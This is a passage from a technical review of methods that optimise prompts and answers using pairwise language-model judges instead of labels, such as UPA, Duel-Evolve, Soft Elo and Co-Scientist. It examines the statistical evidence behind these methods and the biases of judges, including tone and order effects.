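Here ψ is the digamma function and ψ′ is its derivative. When *w* is a whole number, the mean is easy to compute by hand. For 4 soft wins on 5 questions, it is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − 1, or 1.08. For 5 soft wins on 5 questions, it is now 2.28 instead of infinity.

UPA adds up the means and variances along the path. It then ranks the prompts by a lower confidence bound, the total mean minus half the total standard deviation. The table applies this to several paths, with five questions per edge.

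| Path from the starting prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting prompt itself) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One edge with 3 soft wins | 0.33 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
| One edge with 4 soft wins | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Four edges with 3 soft wins each | 1.33 | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| Five edges with 3 soft wins each | 1.67 | 1.84 | 0.75 |

The prompt reached by four modest improvements has a higher estimated quality (1.33) than the prompt reached by one clear improvement (1.08), but it ranks lower because its estimate depends on four uncertain edges. The deeper prompt would rank first if the weight on uncertainty were below about 0.35 instead of 0.5. It would also rank first after a fifth improvement of the same size, because the mean grows in proportion to the number of edges, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

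Peng and colleagues prove that the ranking approaches the true order of quality as the number of comparisons on each edge grows. The proof assumes that the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model. Since UPA also makes only a few comparisons per edge, the proof is weak evidence that the ranking from a single run is accurate.

Degrees of preference also do not fit the model exactly. A soft win of 0.75 can mean that the judge slightly prefers the child every time, yet UPA treats it like a 75 per cent chance of winning. This lets a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair still convey the size of a difference. But that size depends on the numbers attached to "slightly better" and "much better", which UPA assumes are evenly spaced. UPA's estimate of uncertainty is also approximate. Five soft wins of 0.75 total 3.75, as do three outright wins, one soft win of 0.75 and one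 outright loss, so UPA treats the two sets as equally reliable, although the first is far more consistent.

### Are the errors independent?

Adding the variances is correct only if the errors on different edges are independent. UPA draws a new batch of questions for each edge, which makes independence more plausible. However, a child inherits much of its parent's text, so the two may fail on the same kinds of question. If a batch happens to favor the parent, the child may benefit in the same way. The batches also overlap. Two of the benchmarks provide only 50 questions for the search, so each question appears in about ten of the 100 evaluations.

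Peng and colleagues tested the assumption and found a correlation of 0.06 between the errors. A correlation that small weakens the bound only slightly. If it applied to every pair of edges in the four-edge path, the standard deviation would rise from 1.65 to 1.79 and the bound would fall from 0.51 to 0.44.

Errors with a low correlation can still share a constant bias. For example, if the judge prefers longer answers and each revision asks for a little more detail, every edge gets roughly the same undeserved credit. This bias would not show up in the correlation, which measures only whether errors vary together. The path sum would still add up the credit from every edge, so deep prompts would gain the most.

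### A round-robin among five

UPA uses the lower bounds only to make a shortlist, because the top of a ranking of 101 noisy estimates will include some prompts that ranked high by luck. It then compares every pair of the best five on ten new questions, again in both orders, which requires 200 verdicts. A round-robin among all 101 prompts would require 101,000 verdicts, and at the same prices the judging alone would cost about 25 dollars instead of 5 cents.

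UPA then fits a Bradley-Terry quality to each of the five and returns the prompt with the highest. The usual method starts with equal values and repeats the update

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij}}{\sum_{j \ne i} N_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

until the values settle. Here $\gamma_i$ is the exponential of prompt *i*'s quality, $W_{ij}$ is its soft wins against prompt *j*, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of questions on which the two met. The fitting is not strictly necessary. When every pair meets equally often, the fitted qualities put the candidates in the same order as their total wins, so simply counting wins would pick the same prompt. That prompt is the Borda winner of the five.

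The round-robin compares prompts from different branches directly, so errors in the path sums can no longer affect their order. The two stages agreed only moderately on the candidates' ranking (0.618). But the same model judges both stages, so a constant preference for longer answers would influence both the shortlist and the final choice.

Peng and colleagues tested the selection procedure by removing or replacing parts of it.

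| How UPA chose the prompt | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Complete procedure | 69.3% |
| No deduction for uncertainty | 68.4% |
| No round-robin | 68.3% |
| Observed win rates instead of Beta distributions | 68.1% |
| Highest average *Q* in the tree | 65.1% |
| Best result against its own parent | 64.7% |

Choosing the prompt by the tree's own average lowers the score by 4.2 points, and choosing it by the comparison with its parent lowers the score by 4.6. Either loss is most of the 5.5 points that UPA gains over a plain request to think step by step. The search had found better prompts, but the simpler rules did not select them. The three refinements each add about a point, too little to say which matters most. Without the round-robin, for example, UPA did slightly better on the science questions of GPQA and three points worse on BBH-Navigate.

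### Results against other methods

Besides GPQA and BBH-Navigate, the benchmarks were AGIEval-MATH (difficult mathematics problems), LIAR (deciding whether public statements are true) and WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to). The Prompt Duel Optimizer was the best of the other methods that use no labels. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, which searches a pool of prompts instead of a tree.

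| Method | True reward during the search | Average with GPT-4o-mini | Average with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to think step by step | No search | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| *PromptAgent* | Labelled examples | 65.0% | 91.1% |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | None | 67.5% | 90.7% |
| UPA | None | 69.3% | 91.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini answering the questions, UPA beats PromptAgent by 4.3 points, but this doesn't show that comparisons guide the search better than ground truth does. Most of the baseline figures, including PromptAgent's, come from *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who ran these methods to compare them with a method of their own.

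Half of UPA's lead over PromptAgent comes from mathematics, where UPA scored 52.1 per cent and PromptAgent 41.4. PromptAgent searched with true rewards, yet the prompt it returned did worse on the test than the one it started from, a plain request to think step by step, which scored 44.5. Beating this run is therefore a low bar. One possible reason for the drop is that Xiang and colleagues used easier problems for the search than for the test.

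Some details of the comparison favour PromptAgent. Xiang and colleagues tried its five best prompts on the test questions and reported the best result, so the final selection used the test labels. They also spent more on it, $2.71 per benchmark. PromptAgent ran for 12 iterations and UPA for 100, but the difference in budget is smaller than these counts suggest because each PromptAgent iteration can generate a long series of prompts.

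The measures may differ as well. For GPQA, LIAR and BBH-Navigate, Xiang and colleagues give F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms. Peng and colleagues describe all the figures as accuracy. If they copied the F1 scores unchanged, their comparison mixes F1 with accuracy on three of the five benchmarks.

The lead over the Prompt Duel Optimizer is 1.8 points. The five benchmarks have between 150 and 461 test questions each, so the average over all five has a standard error of about 1.2 points. All the methods answered the same questions, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable than this error suggests, but the 1.8-point lead could still be partly luck.

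UPA and PromptAgent differ in their search procedure, how they write revisions and how they make the final selection, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the missing labels. A fairer test would run UPA's own search twice, once with the judge and once with the true reward, as Koh and colleagues did with their web agent.

UPA uses no labels for search or selection, but its settings may have been chosen using labels. Peng and colleagues varied ten settings, including the exploration constant, the weight on uncertainty and the size of the shortlist, and measured accuracy each time. They report that their chosen values best balance performance and cost. If they chose the values from those measurements, the tuning used the true reward. Someone with a new task and no labels would have to assume that the same settings suit it.

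### Stronger models and open-ended tasks

The GPT-5 tests reuse the prompts that UPA found with GPT-4o-mini. The four averages lie within 0.7 points of each other, and the Prompt Duel Optimizer does no better than the plain request to think step by step. GPT-5 has little room to improve on some of these tests, since with the plain request it already answers 99.5 per cent of BBH-Navigate and 97.3 per cent of WSC correctly. On GPQA, where there is more room, UPA's prompt raises the result from 83.1 to 84.2 per cent, a gain of about two questions out of 198.

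Later work suggests that optimised prompts do little for strong models in general. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no gain from four families of prompt optimiser on strong reasoning models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), none of six optimisers raised GPT-5.6's average on chess puzzles. The narrow margins with GPT-5 are therefore better evidence that improving a prompt helps stronger models less than that comparisons cannot guide a search.

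Search without labels is most useful where labels are hardest to get, as with open-ended requests. UPA was also tested on writing, role-play and humanities requests from the MT-Bench benchmark, with ten practice questions for each category. A language-model judge preferred GPT-5's answers with UPA's prompts over its answers without an optimised prompt 61.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 69.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 72.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

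These win rates are weaker evidence than benchmark accuracy, because UPA searched for prompts that one language-model judge favors, and another such judge then assessed the result. If both favor the same superficial features, the win rate will rise without any improvement in quality. Length could easily be one such feature. In a sample that Peng and colleagues print, GPT-5 answers a question as the film character Tony Stark, and its answer is about four times as long with UPA's prompt as without it.

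### What the money buys

A run of UPA costs about $1.41 per benchmark. More than half, 79 cents, pays for GPT-4o to write the revisions. Answering questions and judging the answers during the search costs 56 cents, and final selection costs 6 cents. The method of Xiang and colleagues, which repeatedly revises one prompt and keeps whichever version the judge prefers, costs 12 cents when GPT-4o writes the revisions and averages 66.3 per cent. UPA averages 3 points more but costs about twelve times as much.

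Peng and colleagues also tried different models as the writer and the judge. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the revisions instead of GPT-4o, the average fell from 69.3 to 66.5 per cent, below the Prompt Duel Optimizer. Using GPT-4o as the judge raised the average by only 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled the cost, and using Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought no gain. Their explanation is that even a small model judges well enough when it compares answers in both orders and on a graded scale. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini still answered the questions and could make only limited use of a better prompt.

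## What if the search keeps a pool instead of a tree?

A search that keeps its candidates in one pool can compare any two of them directly, whereas the agent in UPA's tree could compare prompts from different branches only by adding up uncertain gaps along two paths. But a pool of 100 candidates contains 4,950 possible pairs, so the search needs a way to choose which comparisons are worth making.

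All the methods in this section repeat three steps. A language model proposes a new candidate based on one or more parents, a judge compares it with others, and the search chooses the next parents. The candidates are complete prompts, programs or answers.

### A pool of one

The simplest pool holds a single candidate, the incumbent. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a model writes a challenger each round. An evaluator picks the better of the two and explains why, and the winner becomes the incumbent. The explanation goes into a history even if the challenger lost, and the model reads that history before it writes the next challenger.

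This is hill climbing with written reasons, and the reasons matter a lot. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues had the model design molecules that should bind to a given protein and resemble usable drugs. They varied what the model learned from each comparison and averaged the best scores over six proteins.

| Feedback to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Verdicts and reasons | 9.91 |
| Verdicts only | 8.17 |
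| None (independent attempts) | 8.13 |
| Verdicts, with reasons taken from other comparisons | 7.81 |

Verdicts alone were hardly better than no feedback. But this experiment used a true reward, because a docking program calculated how well each molecule should bind. The written feedback also included chemical properties and similarities to known active compounds, which is more than a judge could provide from its own assessment. In another experiment, on prompts, the search used accuracy on labelled examples.

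Only the experiment on drawings relied on a model's judgment. GPT-5-mini compared pictures of unicorns, robots, mushrooms and skylines, favoring a given style such as pixel art or stained glass. After five rounds, the search won at least half of its comparisons with direct attempts for every subject and style, and usually nearly all of them, even when the direct attempts had followed the judge's criteria. The search can therefore produce drawings that a model judge prefers, but the experiment had no outside measure of quality.

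A search that keeps only its current best candidate can lose it to one wrong verdict. Suppose that candidate is the best the search will ever find, and each weaker challenger has a 5 per cent chance of being judged better. The candidate then has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 rounds. A search that also keeps the losers can correct the mistake later.

### Choosing which prompts to compare

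The Prompt Duel Optimizer of Wu and colleagues keeps a pool of 20 to 50 prompts. It treats choosing among them as a dueling bandit problem, which means finding the best option from noisy pairwise results. It picks each pair with the method from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016). The method keeps a Beta distribution for every pair's win rate, much as UPA does for each edge of its tree, and chooses two prompts as follows.

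1. Estimate every win rate optimistically, count how many others each prompt could beat, and keep only the prompts with the highest count.
2. Draw a random win rate for each pair from its distribution. Among the prompts kept, choose the one that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw new win rates against that prompt and choose the opponent with the highest one, leaving out any opponent that is already almost certain to be better.

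The random draws make the search explore. If two prompts have been compared only twice, the draws for that pair vary widely, so a barely tested prompt will sometimes rank first and get another comparison. After fifty comparisons, the draws hardly vary, and the search stops selecting a clearly inferior prompt.

The search returns the Copeland winner, the prompt that wins more than half the time against the largest number of other prompts. At least one such prompt always exists, even when the preferences form a cycle. But a win rate of 51 per cent counts as much as one of 99 per cent, so Wu and colleagues break ties by average win rate.

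In the main experiments, the search ran for 30 rounds of 25 comparisons each. After rounds 10 and 20, it replaced the ten lowest-ranked prompts with revisions of the best three. A separate test on 16 reasoning tasks from BIG-bench Hard compared this with keeping the original pool. The revisions significantly improved the final prompt on eight tasks and made no clear difference on the other eight.

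Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts and judged the answers. On 13 of the 16 tasks, the method had the highest accuracy of five methods that use no labels. One of the other four was the method of Xiang and colleagues, which keeps a single prompt.

How the pairs were chosen had a smaller effect. On one category of web-search questions, the selected prompt scored 4.61 out of 5 after 15 rounds with Double Thompson Sampling, 4.55 with relative UCB (the rule in preference-based MCTS) and 4.48 with random pairs. But Double Thompson Sampling needed fewer comparisons, having already reached 4.52 after five rounds.

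On a task about geometric shapes, the method reached 59.8 per cent accuracy, below the 65.0 per cent of Xiang and colleagues' method. When Wu and colleagues used labels to choose from the same pools, accuracy rose to 71.2 per cent. The search had generated better prompts, but the judge did not select them. When two answers differed, the judge was right only 59 per cent of the time.

### One round of Duel-Evolve

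*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searches for the answer to a single question instead of a prompt for many questions, so its experiments are closer to the situation of an agent with one task.

Duel-Evolve also makes fuller use of each comparison. The Prompt Duel Optimizer treats every pair separately, so a win over B gives it no information about C. Duel-Evolve fits one Bradley-Terry quality θ to each candidate, using all the verdicts so far:

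$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{\text{duels}} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{loser}})}} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2} \sum_i \theta_i^2 \right]$$

The first sum favours qualities that make the observed verdicts likely. The second pulls every quality towards zero, which keeps the estimate finite for a candidate that has won all its duels. It also fixes the zero point of the quality scale, which comparisons alone do not determine.

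The uncertainty of each estimate comes from a simple approximation. If *p* is the fitted chance that the candidate wins a duel, its variance is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + \sum p(1-p)}$$

where the sum covers all its duels. Close contests, with *p* near one half, reduce the uncertainty most.

In this example, the pool has four answers and σ₀ is 1. A has beaten B three times, B has beaten C three times, and D is new. The table shows the estimates before and after one more duel, with standard deviations in brackets.

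| Answer | Quality before | Random draw | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 (0.79) | 0.6 | 0.53 (0.72) |
| B | 0.00 (0.67) | −0.2 | −0.11 (0.66) |
| C | −0.88 (0.79) | −0.5 | −0.92 (0.78) |
| D | 0.00 (1.00) | 1.1 | 0.51 (0.89) |

The search draws one random value for each answer from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation in the second column. D and A have the highest draws, so the judge compares them. B has the same estimated quality as D, but D's wider distribution gives it a better chance of a high draw.

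Suppose the judge prefers D. Refitting the model raises D to 0.51 and lowers A to 0.53. It also lowers B slightly, because B's quality depends partly on its losses to A. If the search stopped here, it would still return A, because D's one win over A is not enough to outweigh A's record.

The search then draws again to choose parents, and adds some recent answers whose quality is still uncertain. It gives the model the parents and their estimated qualities, and the model writes a new batch of answers. Before the next round, the search sets aside any answer whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound in the pool. With bounds of one standard deviation, C narrowly stays in the pool, since its upper bound of −0.14 is above A's lower bound of −0.19.

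The variance formula ignores that C's quality depends on B's, which is uncertain. A full calculation would give C a standard deviation of 0.84 before the duel instead of 0.79. The approximation always underestimates the standard deviation, so the search may discard answers slightly too soon.

As in UPA, the judge sees each pair in both orders, but Duel-Evolve discards the result unless the same answer wins both times. If the judge finds two answers equally good, that result doesn't update the model, and the search may use more compute to compare the same pair again.

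### What the extra computation bought

Karlekar and colleagues tested Duel-Evolve on 150 multiple-choice questions from MathBench, using Gemma-3-4B both to generate answers and to judge them. Accuracy rose from 57 to 90 per cent in the first ten rounds and reached 94 per cent by round 64. The best of the other methods, Feedback Descent, reached about 72 per cent.

Duel-Evolve generated 12 answers per round, or about 1,800 per question over 150 rounds, while Feedback Descent generated one per round. But Duel-Evolve reached 90 per cent after only about 120 revisions per question, fewer than Feedback Descent would generate in 150 rounds, so the number of answers can't explain the whole lead. Duel-Evolve may also have used many more comparisons, but Karlekar and colleagues do not report how many it used.

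Best-of-N should have been the most useful baseline. It used the same judge and Bradley-Terry fit to choose among independent answers, so it could have shown how much of the result came from revising answers rather than choosing between them. But Karlekar and colleagues do not give *N*. Each question has only four options, so even a modest number of attempts will usually include the right one, but a small *N* would put Best-of-N at a disadvantage.

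The comparison with GEPA, a prompt optimiser that uses labelled examples, is weak evidence about the value of labels because GEPA writes one prompt for all the questions, while Duel-Evolve works on each question separately. GEPA's final prompt also included rules for electrical circuits and the dice game craps, which suggests that it had adapted too closely to its training questions.

On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve solved 37.4 per cent with Gemma-3-27B, over 12 percentage points more than Feedback Descent or GEPA. Best-of-N beat both, so Duel-Evolve's lead over its closest rival was smaller. The budgets also differed more than they did in mathematics. Duel-Evolve generated up to 8,000 programs per problem (40 per round for 200 rounds), while Karlekar and colleagues stopped GEPA after 125 iterations because it was slow.

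The programming runs also used a partial true reward. Each problem comes with one to four public tests, and both the writer and the judge received the results of running each program on them. The other iterative methods had this feedback too. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee passing the hidden ones. The judge also used a list of priorities written for programming contests, beginning with whether the program runs and reads its input correctly. The mathematics result is therefore better evidence for search without a true reward, although it comes from one small model.

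### Taking the reward out of an existing search

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces parts of GEPA's reward with comparisons, which is a closer test than comparing two unrelated methods. GEPA normally uses labels twice in each round. Its gate accepts a new prompt only if it scores higher than its parent on a few training examples. GEPA then selects parents using scores from a labelled validation set.

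In the new gate, a judge compares the answers that the parent and the child give to three training examples. The child passes if it wins at least as many of the three verdicts as its parent. In the simplest variant, called Direct, the judge sees only the examples and the two sets of answers. Adaptive Focus also gives the judge a criterion, which a model chooses every ten rounds from accuracy, sound reasoning and overall quality. Both variants still use the labelled scores to select parents.

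Soft Elo replaces those scores too. It gives every prompt an Elo rating, as in chess, starting at 1,600. A new prompt plays its parent and three random members of the pool, with three verdicts per match. If the child is rated *d* points above its opponent (a negative number if it is rated below), its expected score and the points it gains from each verdict are

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}, \qquad \text{gain} = 32\,c\,(S - E)$$

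where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight *c* is between 0 and 1. It measures how confident the agent was in its own previous response, not how confident the judge is in the verdict.

With *c* at 1, a child rated 1,600 gains 20 points for beating an opponent rated 1,700 and drops 12 points for losing. Elo is a running version of the Bradley-Terry model, and a lead of 174 Elo points corresponds to one unit of quality in that model. Unlike Duel-Evolve, Elo updates the ratings after each verdict and never refits earlier ones.

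The search picks the next parent at random but favours high ratings. A lead of 200 points makes a prompt 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. A child that wins all twelve verdicts against opponents rated 1,600 rises to about 1,746. It is then only about twice as likely to be chosen as a prompt still at 1,600, so Soft Elo spreads the search across many prompts.

Liu and colleagues tested six variants with five models on four tasks, for 20 comparisons with ordinary GEPA. They emphasise that the best variant in each comparison always matches or beats GEPA, but this is a weak test because a user has to choose a variant in advance. If all six were exactly as good as GEPA and differed only by luck, we would still expect the best of them to come out ahead in about 17 of the 20 comparisons. The variants' individual results are less impressive.

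| Variant | Labels for parent selection | Wins, ties, losses against GEPA | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | 11, 1, 8 | +0.2 |
| Solved examples for the judge, without their scores | Yes | 8, 0, 12 | −1.2 |
| Solved examples for the judge, with their scores | Yes | 13, 1, 6 | +3.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | Yes | 17, 0, 3 | +3.2 |
| Plain Elo (no confidence weight) | No | 11, 2, 7 | +0.7 |
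| Soft Elo | No | 12, 1, 7 | +0.6 |

On average, Soft Elo did about as well as GEPA, which is a good result for a method with less access to labels. But individual results vary a lot, and the test sets contain only 30 to 50 items. On PUPA, a task about protecting private information, three Soft Elo runs with the same settings scored 54.6, 59.3 and 64.4 per cent.

One of Soft Elo's losses is too large and consistent to be chance. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, Soft Elo scored 59.3 per cent and GEPA 77.0. Twelve more Soft Elo runs with various step sizes scored between 57.6 and 74.4, all below GEPA. Changing the judge did not help either, with scores of 59.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.3 for Gemma-4. Direct, which gives the judge the same information but keeps labels for parent selection, scored 77.2. So the comparisons worked as a gate on this task, and scores fell when Elo ratings also chose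 the parents.

Liu and colleagues call Soft Elo completely reward-free during evolution, but they used labels to choose the final prompt. For every method, they report the test score of the prompt that did best on the labelled validation set. A user without labels would have to choose another way, such as taking the prompt with the highest rating, and Liu and colleagues do not report that prompt's test score. The choice of selection method could make a large difference, because in UPA, changing only the final selection removed most of the gain.

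The search may also have used labels. GEPA gives labelled results from training examples to the model that revises its prompts, and Liu and colleagues left that step unchanged. In their description of the software, the new gate also comes after GEPA's own check on the training examples. If that check remained active, the judge could reject a child that had passed it but could not accept one that had failed.

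Soft Elo makes about 2.4 times as many model calls as GEPA, mostly for the extra matches, although each verdict is short. The extra calls are worthwhile only where labels are expensive, and even then choosing the final prompt takes 12 to 30 validation examples. Liu and colleagues also tried their gate on code, where the variant that kept the full reward for parent selection won most often.

### A tournament of scientific hypotheses

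Given a research goal, Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, compares them in an Elo tournament and revises the best. A true reward is especially hard to get for this task. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in May 2026.

Co-Scientist runs several copies of Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. One generates hypotheses from the literature, and another reviews them. In each match, the model simulates a scientific debate over two hypotheses and picks a winner. It then improves the highest-rated hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or finding more evidence. It also groups similar hypotheses to avoid duplicates, and summarises recurring arguments from the debates so that it can take them into account in later hypotheses.

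Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system spent more time. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on an independent ground truth. Later hypotheses are revised from earlier winners using the judge's past arguments, so they should get higher ratings even if the judge's standards have little to do with scientific merit.

Human experts gave weaker support. Specialists ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 goals the specialists had set. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But the average across four systems is always 2.5, and with only 11 goals the 0.14 difference could easily be chance. Four language models also ranked the systems, and all four put Co-Scientist first.

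The laboratory tests provide evidence from outside the system. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose five existing drugs from the 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. Those three already had some evidence in their favour. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no such evidence. Experts picked three to test, and one, KIRA6, was effective.

KIRA6 was selective mainly against one of the four leukaemia cell lines. It inhibited that line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a non-cancerous control. Inhibiting two of the other lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, more than for the control cells. In a separate study of liver fibrosis, experts chose three of the system's top-ranked targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers.

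These results show that the system can suggest hypotheses worth testing, at least when experts help to choose. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that experiments in laboratory dishes supported the candidates in expert-guided settings. The tests don't show whether the tournament ranks hypotheses well. To find out, the researchers would also have had to test some low-ranked hypotheses and see whether they failed more often.

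One test did check the system's first choice against a known answer. Microbiologists had discovered how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published it. They asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread, and after two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from many different viruses to enter new hosts. This is good evidence that the system can rank a correct hypothesis first, but it is a single case.

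Later work adds experimental results to the process. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor and had it design a safer way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin materials. The reactor produced a layered material that was structurally similar to the intended one in important ways. A search that can run such experiments no longer depends only on its own debates, because a failed experiment counts against a hypothesis no matter how many debates it has won.

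## Are a model's comparisons more reliable than its scores?

A model often picks the best of a few finished candidates more reliably by comparing them than by scoring each one separately. In direct tests, agents that chose by comparison solved 5 percentage points more tasks in code repair and 10 points more in computer use. But the scores in those tests were coarse. Other experiments show that a confident tone sways a model's comparisons far more than its scores. Many verdicts also change when the model reads the candidates in a different order.

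### The case for comparing

A judge that sees two candidates together needs no shared scale, and the differences between them are in plain view.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write several solutions to a problem and then judge them. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 solutions the top score of 10 and returned one that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared solutions in pairs, a faster, correct solution won.

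In each comparison, the model reasons about both solutions and rates each from 1 to 10. The search chooses the pairs as follows.

1. Pair the solutions at random, then add comparisons until each has met at least two opponents. The added opponents are ones with similar results so far.
2. Sort the solutions by their results and compare close neighbours, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. Repeat until the budget runs out.
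3. Return the solution with the highest weighted win rate.

The weighted win rate of solution *i* is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win over *j*, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings. Suppose a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7. The win has a weight of 0.67 and the loss 0.11, so the weighted win rate is 0.86 instead of 0.5. Unlike a Bradley-Terry fit, this formula ignores how strong the opponents were.

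| Test | Model | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 16 solutions | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests, 16 solutions | Qwen3-4B | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite, 8 patches | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| Programming benchmarks, 64 model calls | Qwen3-4B | about 33% | about 45% |

SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The judge saw only the report and the proposed patches, with no test results. Taking the first patch every time, with no selection, fixed 26.3 per cent of the bugs. Selecting by separate scores fixed six more bugs than that, and selecting by comparisons fixed 21 more.

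The two methods may not have used the same number of model calls in this test. Scoring eight patches takes eight calls, but Singh and colleagues don't say how many comparisons they allowed for SWE-bench Lite. In their other tests, they allowed one to three per candidate. They did match the number of calls in the last row of the table, where one method wrote 32 solutions and scored each once, while the other wrote 16 and made 48 comparisons. The comparison method did clearly better, although it had half as many solutions to choose from.

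Even that test doesn't separate the effect of comparing solutions from the effect of judging them more often. With 48 comparisons among 16 solutions, each solution is judged six times on average, while the other method judges each solution once. Koh and colleagues' web agent improved greatly when they averaged twenty scores per page, and averaging several scores per solution might have helped the other method here.

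Ties probably explain much of why separate scoring did worse than comparisons. Singh and colleagues show three SWE-bench cases in which only the comparisons found a working patch. In all three, separate scoring returned the first patch and ranked most of the others in the order the model wrote them. This would happen if many patches got the same score and the software broke ties by position. A finer scale or repeated scoring could therefore have narrowed the gap.

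In one of these cases, two patches added the same line, but one indented it wrongly, and the judge detected the error only when given both patches. In another case, comparing patches led the judge to choose one that changed two files and looked thorough but broke other code, over a simpler one that worked.

Comparisons also helped guide a search in which the model repeatedly merged groups of four solutions into new ones. Every two rounds, the model judged its 16 current solutions and kept the best eight. On AIME 2025, the search with comparisons reached 93.3 per cent accuracy faster than the search without judging. The search with separate scores was slower than both. However, the test has only 30 problems.

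Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring may depend on the model. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites results on RewardBench, a test of evaluators, where GPT-4o was right 90.5 per cent of the time when comparing and 88.0 per cent when scoring. Smaller models did better when scoring, but this is not a general rule, because Qwen3-4B gained from comparing.

### How tone sways a comparison

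The strongest evidence against comparisons comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025). They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts or correcting its errors. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

The rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35 per cent of cases when the judge compared the two directly, but in only 9 per cent when it scored them separately. All four judges showed this difference, and all three style changes had similar effects.

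A second experiment used 400 requests with formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, judges scoring them separately gave them equal scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time. When comparing them directly, the judges called a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time, although the instructions allowed ties. In other pairs, the worse answer broke one or two of the rules. Giving that answer an assertive tone made the judges' comparisons much less accurate but had little effect on the accuracy of their scores.

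These results and those of Singh and colleagues may have the same cause. A judge that gives most answers the same score is not easily influenced by tone, but it also misses small bugs. When asked to find a difference between two answers, a judge will report one whether or not it matters. Separate scores worked well in the formatting tests because a broken rule is explicit, so the judge can find it without comparing answers. They worked badly for code because several solutions looked correct on their own.

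The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Tripathi and colleagues read the verdicts from the probabilities of the possible replies and left testing judges that reason first to later work. The judges in V1 reasoned first, which may make them harder to distract. The 35 per cent figure may not apply to recent reasoning models, because none has been tested on these rewritten answers.

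### The order of the candidates

Researchers measure order effects by showing a judge the same pair twice, once in each order. Brocai and Becker (2026) did this in *Pair Difficulty Matters* with texts for schoolchildren and with student essays. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers chatbot answers that contain advertising, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) covers long texts.

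| Judge | Material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Student essays | 27% |
| Gemma-3-4B | School texts | 78% |
| Best of eight judges | Answers with advertising | 24% |
| Average of eight judges | Answers with advertising | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | Long texts, one dataset | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Long texts, another dataset | 79% |

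Some of these changes are close to random, but others strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge (2026)*, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself on 908 pairs of summaries, and for 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on only 142 pairs and favoured one position less strongly. The favoured position can also depend on the type of text. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it had chosen the first text 97 per cent of the time on school texts but only 3 per cent of the time on student essays. A correction that an agent learns on one task could therefore make its comparisons worse on another.

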